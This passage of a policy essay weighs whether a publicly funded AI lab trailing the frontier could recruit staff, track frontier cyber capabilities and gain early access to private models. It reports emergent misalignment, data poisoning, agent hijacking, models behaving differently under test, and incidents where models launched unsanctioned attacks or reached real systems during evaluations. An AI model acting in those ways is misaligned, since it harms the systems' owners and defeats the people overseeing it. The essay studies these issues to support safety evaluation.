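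AISI's record is therefore better evidence about staffing a safety institute than about staffing a frontier lab. AISI is a good place to study whether a model will help a terrorist, but researchers cannot design the next large model there, and Ai2 lost researchers who wanted to do that kind of work. AISI is also small, and hiring 100 people who care strongly about public service is easier than hiring 500, because the later recruits will include more people for whom salary and career matter most.

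How long people stay matters as much as whether they join, but the evidence on this is weaker. *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a summary of a Financial Times report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes several AISI employees on sick leave with stress, and low morale from a heavy schedule of testing unreleased models. A former employee attributed this to people believing they are working on the world's most important problem, which can make the culture stressful and sometimes toxic. The same belief probably helps AISI recruit. But these accounts don't show how many people leave, and the Financial Times found similar stress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so moving to a company would not necessarily help.

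Some researchers leave companies for reasons that could draw them to a public lab. John Langford led a research group at Microsoft called AI Frontiers, which the company moved into Microsoft AI, the division that had hired the Ai2 researchers. He has since resigned. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* quotes his description of the division's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". This is his side of a dispute, and Microsoft's web page for the group describes it as continuing its research. Still, a division that attracted people who wanted to build large models lost someone who wanted to look for better methods. EFAI and SPRIND hope to find such methods, so they may have an advantage with researchers like Langford if they can give them enough chips to test their ideas.

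Concern about safety may also draw researchers to a public lab, but not reliably. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of failing to act responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 per cent. But according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he was still working there. People who share a fear of AI may disagree about where they can do most to reduce the danger, and many will think they can do most inside the companies.

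### Could governments call researchers home?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers could "call home" a large proportion of leading AI researchers, perhaps a majority, with good salaries and a project worth joining. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China.

The figure is much weaker evidence for this than it looks. The memo took the 100 most-cited people with the tag "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, in October 2025. It then counted everyone who worked outside the US and China or came from somewhere else. This includes a French researcher at a company in California, who is the sort of person the argument is about, but also a Canadian professor who has always worked in Montreal, although she never left. The memo does not separate these groups, so we cannot tell from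 the 87 how many people might return. The count shows only that few of the most-cited researchers, 13 of the 100, come from the US or China and also work in one of them.

"Outside the US and China" also covers most of the world, so an Indian or Iranian researcher would count towards the 87 even if their country never joined the partnership. It would be better to count only citizens of likely member states who now work abroad, and then find out how many of them would consider moving.

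Citations are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. They accumulate over a career, so the list favours people whose best-known papers are old. It also omits anyone who has no Google Scholar profile or chose a different tag. The memo notes that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, so some of the people with the most relevant experience may have published little about it recently. An engineer who keeps a large training run going when thousands of chips are failing might be more useful to a new lab than a famous professor, but would probably not be on the list.

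The idea could still work. A lab does not need 87 of the top 100, and a few well-known researchers could attract many younger ones. Ai2 lost the core of its main model team when about ten people left, so hiring a similar group could give a new lab a good start. Abecassis and colleagues also recommend having only a few main sites, fewer than there are member countries, so that enough talented people work together. This is sensible, but it means that many researchers would be asked to move to a country other than their own. A Polish researcher in California, for example, might feel no more at home in Munich than in London.

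The larger difficulty is that the memo relies partly on the lab being near the frontier to attract the researchers who are supposed to bring it there. It expects the partnership to need an inspiring vision, enough resources and "leading-edge tasks" to attract them, and elsewhere mentions access to frontier-scale infrastructure. A lab that trails badly will not be able to offer the last two. Governments could buy the chips first, which is expensive but within their power, but the lab would still lack a reputation for leading work, which they cannot buy.

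Meta's experience suggests that chips and money can attract researchers to a lab that is behind. According to the memo, Meta appeared to struggle to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite its abundant computing power and data. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Meta had hired four notable researchers from OpenAI for its new superintelligence group. A public lab with CFG's budget might be able to recruit in a similar way if its pay rules allowed it. A lab like EFAI would have to attract researchers mostly by appealing to home and mission.

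### Taking safety researchers from the companies

If a public lab did recruit well, it could weaken safety work at private labs. Ho and colleagues worry that their proposed AI Safety Project would draw safety researchers away from frontier developers, where the most dangerous systems are likely to appear first. They think safety research may be best done alongside the people building the models, because researchers then understand the systems better and companies have experts on hand when something goes wrong. They present this as a possibility and give no data on how much safety work would be lost.

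The seriousness of the problem depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Ho and colleagues also hope that the project's prestige and resources would attract people who would not otherwise work on AI safety, and those people are a clear gain. Suppose a share *s* of recruits would otherwise have done safety work at a frontier developer, where such work is worth *v* times as much as at the public lab. If the rest would not have worked on safety, the lab increases the total value of safety work as long as *s* × *v* is less than 1. If *s* is 40 per cent, for example, the lab reduces that total only if safety work is worth more than 2.5 times as much at a frontier developer.

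This calculation probably overstates the loss in some ways, because companies can hire replacements and some recruits would have left anyway, as Coxon did. Hiring someone who was already leaving keeps them in the field. But a replacement may take years to learn what a senior safety researcher knows about a company's systems, and may have less authority to delay a release. Losing a few senior researchers could therefore matter much more than the average suggests. A public lab should be more cautious about recruiting the head of a company's safety team than about recruiting its junior members.

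Training new researchers would reduce the competition for staff. Wallich, who manages a fellowship for AI safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that safety staff and investment at public institutions are not growing as fast as private AI research. If he is right, a public lab that only hires existing experts leaves the main shortage in place. A lab that spends part of its budget on training could supply researchers to both itself and the companies, although the companies might hire many of those it trains.

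Ho and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could keep their jobs at companies while holding a second post or an advisory role at the public project. The three Ai2 researchers who joined Microsoft kept their university posts, so such arrangements are possible. But at a safety institute, a researcher with a salary and shares from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest whenever the institute criticised OpenAI's models, and other companies might refuse to let that person examine theirs. Dual posts would be easier to defend for research on general methods than for testing a particular company's system.

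## What can a lab behind the frontier not see for itself?

People inside a frontier developer are the first to learn what the newest models can do, how they go wrong, how to train them and what is likely to come next. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a public lab brings first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's systems, but that knowledge will be out of date within a year. Studying smaller or older models is a good substitute for only some of what insiders learn.

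### What the newest models can do

Hacking provides the clearest record of what a lab behind the frontier cannot see. AISI, which gets models from their developers before release, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and had AI models try to take it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the network has about 20 machines in four sections and that each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-run bank.

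The table gives results for six models. The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The result for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that AISI tested with its US counterpart, comes from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

| Model | Announced | Result on The Last Ones |
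|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Same model, further trained | Finished 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | Finished 1 of 10 |

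Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that finishes 30 per cent of the time from one that finishes 60 per cent. But Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, and a lab with only Opus 4.6 would have seen a model that got halfway and stopped.

On long tasks, a small improvement in reliability at each step can cause a large jump in the success rate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack. The model then succeeds with probability *p*³², which is about 3 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent, 27 per cent when it is 96 per cent, and about half when it is 98 per cent. A lab with a weaker model could measure the reliability of each step and work out that success was near. But real attacks are less regular. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell from the record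 whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, produced a bigger jump. It has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a route through it. A model has to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from a protected research domain. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour not seen on any of AISI's earlier networks.

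Flaws in the test made Zero Energy easier. A router error let the models reach internal systems from the start, some Windows protections were off, and there was no security team. But if all three models faced the same network, these flaws cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

The difference was smaller on shorter tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of its hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). A lab with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have seen some of the relevant skill, but not what happens when a model has enough of it to work alone for 15 hours, the median time GPT-6.2 Astra took.

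### What a lab six or twelve months behind would have seen

These results let us work out when a trailing lab would have seen the same abilities in its own models. The dates below assume its lag is the same for hacking as for everything else, and count Zero Energy from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

| First success | Frontier | Lab 6 months behind | Lab 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
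| The Last Ones | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| Zero Energy | September 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 |

When AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, a lab six months behind would have had models about as good as those of June. They would probably have finished The Last Ones in some attempts and Zero Energy in none. A lab twelve months behind would have had something like Opus 4.5, which could not finish either. Even a lab about three months behind would have had no model that could finish Zero Energy, because GPT-6 Astra came out only in September.

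The trailing lab could have done better by downloading someone else's model. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes it, planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking, so a lab twelve months behind would learn nothing about new capabilities from its own models that it could not have learned earlier from a downloaded one.

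Open-weight models still give a lab only an imprecise view of what frontier models can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, both at writing exploits and on The Last Ones. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model completes a task in one attempt in ten, a lab that runs ten attempts has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model cannot do the task.

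A lab could partly make up for an older model by letting it work for longer, since AISI found that performance on its networks kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens. Repeated attempts are also inexpensive. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 costs $46. Training a small model specifically for hacking may help less. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that much of the recent gain is a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, and a small lab would lack those too.

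A trailing lab can read AISI's reports. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and published less than three weeks later. Waiting three weeks to learn that a model can break into a hardened network is much better than waiting six months. But the lab cannot rerun the test with the Windows protections switched on or a security team watching, and defenders would most want those results.

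### How the newest models go wrong

Some failures appear in small models as well as large ones. One of the best examples is emergent misalignment, where training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

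Other researchers soon got the same effect from much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. They found misaligned answers in up to 40 per cent of cases. The effect still appeared, at lower rates, in models with half a billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as the planned EUROPA model would have.

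Later work has repeated the finding on the same three subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts unrelated to their training, running each prompt eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent after medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after sports training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, from zero to 40.7 per cent.

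The studies used different questions and training data, so these percentages cannot show how the failure rate changes with model size. They do show that the failure occurs across a wide range of sizes, so a trailing lab can study its causes, but they do not predict how often it would occur in a frontier model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also questions whether emergent misalignment and its reversal are robust at all. A public lab with modest hardware could help settle that.

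The lab would even have an advantage over an outsider who can only buy answers from a better model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Repeating this requires the model's weights, which such an outsider would not have.

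Data poisoning is a second case in which researchers have learned about larger models by studying small ones. An attacker plants documents in the training data so that a certain phrase later triggers bad behaviour. The AI Security Institute studied such attacks in 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, using models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The researchers concluded that such attacks may be easier than previously believed.

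That result required comparing models of several sizes. A trailing lab can study other failures the same way, by checking whether an effect grows, shrinks or stays level as its models get bigger. The method is weakest when a failure depends on an ability that none of the lab's models has.

The chance that a model does something harmful is the chance that it is able to, multiplied by the chance that it does so when able. If an old model finds a way around a restriction in 1 per cent of runs and uses it in 30 per cent of those, it will break the restriction in 0.3 per cent of runs, and a lab that tests it a hundred times will probably see nothing wrong. If a newer model finds a way around in 60 per cent of runs and also uses it in 30 per cent of those, it will break the restriction in 18 per cent of runs.

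Reports of models that behave differently under test, or that get around the people and software overseeing them, often concern failures that require a certain level of ability. A model has to recognise a test, for example, before it can treat it differently. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The newer model may have been more capable of such attacks, more inclined to carry them out, or both, and only someone who could vary the conditions it was tested under could tell which.

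### Do remedies carry over as well?

Safety methods are harder to transfer than findings about failures, because a method that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one. To reduce misalignment in the Llama-3.3-70B study, researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model, then pushed the misaligned model towards it. This cut the share of misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the version of the method. A lab with its own 70-billion-parameter model could try to improve on that, but testing whether the same method works on GPT-6 Astra would require Astra's weights.

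A small-model result can also be a useful warning. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models worked and did little damage to their other abilities, but that fine-tuning could undo it. If a safeguard fails on a small model that anyone can retrain, developers have good reason to test it harder before relying on it for a large one.

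A lab can partly imitate the problem of controlling a stronger model by using its own weaker model to supervise its better one. If supervision fails across that gap, it will probably fail across a larger one. Success is harder to interpret, because the gap between two old models may not resemble the gap between a human and a model that can do original security research, so a trailing lab is better placed to rule methods out than to confirm that they work.

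### Knowing how to train a large model

Scientific papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out most of the failed attempts, and often the small judgements that an experienced team makes. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none had succeeded from published papers alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Frontier developers publish much less than those physicists did, because their methods are trade secrets.

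Even complete publication may not be enough. Microsoft hired the core of Ai2's OLMo team, although OLMo's weights, data and code were free. Microsoft may have wanted talented people for new work more than help with OLMo, but that also suggests that the team knew things the files did not contain.

Some of this knowledge can be gained only at large scale. Suppose a processor fails on average once every five years. In a cluster of 11,400, about what EFAI might get, one will fail roughly every four hours. In a cluster of 400,000, the number in CFG's proposed lab, one will fail about every seven minutes. If each failure stops the whole run and restarting takes ten minutes, the smaller cluster loses around 4 per cent of its time and the larger one can barely make progress. Engineers at the larger cluster have to invent ways to keep the run going despite failures, which engineers at the smaller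 one would not have had to learn.

A public lab behind the frontier would miss recent practice, especially in using AI systems to develop new models. A company whose newest model writes code and runs experiments for months before release learns where the model makes mistakes, how much checking its work needs and which safeguards slow everyone down. An outsider starts learning this on release day, when the company may already have moved on to the next model. By training its own model, the public lab would still learn a great deal, including how to prepare data, what goes wrong in a training run and how long a safety test delays the schedule. Most of that would be useful even if the lab were two years behind.

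AI may also make know-how easier to recover. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, because restricting access to such tools achieves little if an agent can recreate them from a paper. If agents become good at this, a follower will need fewer people who have done the job before. But the agents would still need the developer to have published something they could work from.

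### Early warning

Insiders also know which training runs are under way and can test a model before it is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Without human help, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. The public learned of this possibility weeks before Astra's release only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

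The two versions of Mythos Preview show how much can change between announcements. AISI found that the later version doubled the success rate on The Last Ones, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, and finished a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so outsiders who count releases would not have known about the improvement.

However, good access does not guarantee accurate forecasts. AISI had some of the best access of any public body and still underestimated how quickly models would improve at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months (growing 2.8 times a year). By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months (5.9 times a year), and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both rates. AISI also expected that no model released in 2026 would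 solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But its access meant it learned of its errors quickly and could tell the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency.

The deputy technology chief of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from September 2026, the earliest date would be January 2027. A lab twelve months behind would reach that level in September 2027, up to eight months after criminals could have downloaded a model with the same ability. Its own models would come too late to provide a warning, although the lab could still help to explain an attack that had already happened.

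### Which research a lag spoils

Theoretical work loses the least. A proof about when one system can reliably check another remains valid when OpenAI releases a better model, although the release may show that one of the proof's assumptions was unrealistic. Much interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, can also be done far behind the frontier, because access to a model's weights matters more than having the best model. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for some of its work. Newer models may represent things differently, however, so interpretability methods need an occasional check on a current system.

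Evaluation methods remain useful if they concern how to measure. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is stable enough, which should save money on a model of any age. But a lab without the newest models may miss errors in the tests it designs for them. AISI's reviewers did not notice the router error in Zero Energy. A lab whose best model was GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded a failure on every run and might have kept believing that the network was sound.

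A trailing lab's capability forecasts are much worse because it lacks the most recent results, which are the most likely to overturn a trend. It can use other people's data, but then its forecasts depend on what they publish. Safeguards for the newest systems are the hardest for a trailing lab to develop. A filter that stops last year's model from helping a hacker has to be tested again on a model that can invent its own hacking techniques, and attackers will try to break it with the best model they can get.

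## Can early access to private models replace building them?

A trailing lab could test its safeguards on the newest model without building one, if the developer gave it access. AISI already works this way. How well access can replace building a model depends on how much the developer shows its testers, how long it gives them and who can end the arrangement.

### The ladder of access

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues explained why testers who can only question a model and read its answers may miss serious faults, such as a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) classifies the deeper kinds of access that companies could offer. The table lists the main kinds from least to most access.

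| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get a released model to do | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Early interface | The same, before the public has the model | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly how dangerous the model's abilities are | Whether better prompting would get more out of it |
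| Visible reasoning | Whether the model lacked the skill or held back | Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer |
| Weights | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions do not bring out | How the model came to be this way |
| Training data and staff | Whether the company's own safety claims hold up | Whatever the company withholds or does not know |

The table's order is approximate, because a company can offer something near the bottom while refusing something above it. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, can talk to employees but cannot see how the company designs its models.

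METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the middle rungs work together. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If a finished model fails to break into a network, for example, it may lack the skill or it may have refused. If the railfree version fails too, lack of skill is the likelier explanation, and evaluators may be able to tell from the reasoning whether the model tried. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

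Some useful kinds of access give testers more than the model's visible reasoning but less than its weights. A developer can let testers see the probability that the model gives to each possible next token, so that they need far fewer runs to estimate how often it does something rare. If a model gives a certain dangerous one-line answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the probabilities can feed in that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single run. This works less well for a 15-hour hacking attempt, which could succeed in countless ways. A developer can also let testers fine-tune the model on their own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

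Testers can get access to a model's weights without owning a copy, either by working in the developer's offices or by using an interface that lets them read and change the model's internal activity while the weights stay on the company's servers. A public lab with such access could take the honesty method that researchers have tried on Llama-3.3-70B and try it on GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues think this kind of access gives the most accurate results, but it is also the riskiest for the company, because a tester who sees enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it.

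Access to training data and staff can settle questions that access to the model cannot. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research by AI systems and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Testing Claude would not have revealed these problems.

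Testers also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Setup can take up much of a short window. If a new test takes three days to get working, a five-day window leaves two days for results, while a 20-day window leaves 17, more than eight times as many. However, the developer may keep changing the model during a longer window, in which case the version it releases will differ slightly from the one the testers examined.

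### What the British and American governments get

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models under agreements that companies can decline. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary and gives examples of their results.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf, and attacked it again after release. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The early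 access seems to have helped mainly by teaching CAISI how the system worked before the main test.

AISI focused on whether the same product and GPT-5 could help someone misuse biology. TMCnet's summary describes unusually deep access for a government: versions with some protections lifted, OpenAI's internal policies, and the reasoning of the models that monitor other models. The two sides met weekly. AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI made changes in response, including retraining. The findings improved both products but did not stop OpenAI from releasing them. These examples come from OpenAI itself, so they probably show the arrangement at its best.

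NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 CAISI evaluations to date, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so every major US developer was taking part. But CAISI had no permanent basis in law, and the government had forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

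An executive order of June 2026 gives the US government a more regular role in model releases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies will set a classified benchmark for hacking ability. They will then ask participating developers for access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the EU code's minimum. The author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a multinational lab could not tell in advance whether it would qualify.

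Much of this testing happens out of public view. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). AISI is more open about its testing for hacking, so its reports are more useful to a public lab in Europe or Canada than a larger American programme with a secret benchmark.

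Government testers can also lose independence from their own governments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A lab that answers to several states would be less exposed to this risk, because no single government could redirect its testers.

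### The EU's wait for Mythos

A government with no access arrangement may have to ask for a model, as the European Commission did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By contrast, AISI tested the model before Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it to selected companies for defensive work.

In May, OpenAI gave the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, while talks with Anthropic continued. Mint, citing a CNBC report, says that Anthropic told the Commission it needed permission from the US government, and that the Commission then raised the matter with Washington. The US government reportedly opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general.

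On 1 June the Commission confirmed that it had held "several productive meetings" with Anthropic and welcomed "potential future access". CNA reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would probably receive the model once the two sides reached an agreement. That month, Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5, to approved partners, and the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Mythos.

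ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, and a Commission spokesman confirmed on the 10th that the agency was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from when selected partners received Mythos 5. The EU got its first Mythos model five months after Mythos Preview was announced, although the model it received was newer than Preview.

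The developer's choice clearly mattered, since OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the same agency in the same months and OpenAI agreed much sooner. It is harder to judge how far the US government was responsible, because the claim that Anthropic needed its permission comes from Anthropic, through press reports. If the claim is accurate, the US government could veto what a European agency tested. But Britain's AISI is also a foreign agency, so any American objection in April either did not apply to Britain or came too late to stop AISI's access.

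There is little evidence that anyone doubted ENISA's competence. AISI did have an advantage, since it had tested earlier Anthropic models and had simulated networks ready to use. Since the summer, companies have also had more reason to refuse a tester whose competence they doubt. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had set up evaluations that let its models act beyond the intended boundaries. Anthropic paused external cyber testing after three Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations, and Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that it restarted with new controls by the end of August. A company about to hand over a model without safeguards now has good reason to ask whether the tester's network can contain it.

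Waiting for access to private models was a better way for the EU to see frontier capabilities than building its own models would have been. If the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, a tester who waits three months for access tests a model whose successors may already handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. For a lab whose own models are a year behind, the gap is eightfold. The EU spent months negotiating access and very little money, but it could not decide when it would get that access.

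### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, companies have begun to offer access closer to that in the bottom row of the table. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That pledge is weaker, since companies could keep it without letting an auditor into their offices.

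Anthropic first named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an independent evaluator. This was an awkward choice because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

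The right to publish was more contentious. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks.

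A week later Anthropic announced a much better arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes a further term that lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

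OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
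| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, although METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
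| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may turn out to be true, but evaluators are unlikely to learn what the company would prefer to hide if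 it approves the people they interview.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports, and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, employees will probably consider the dismissals when deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem.

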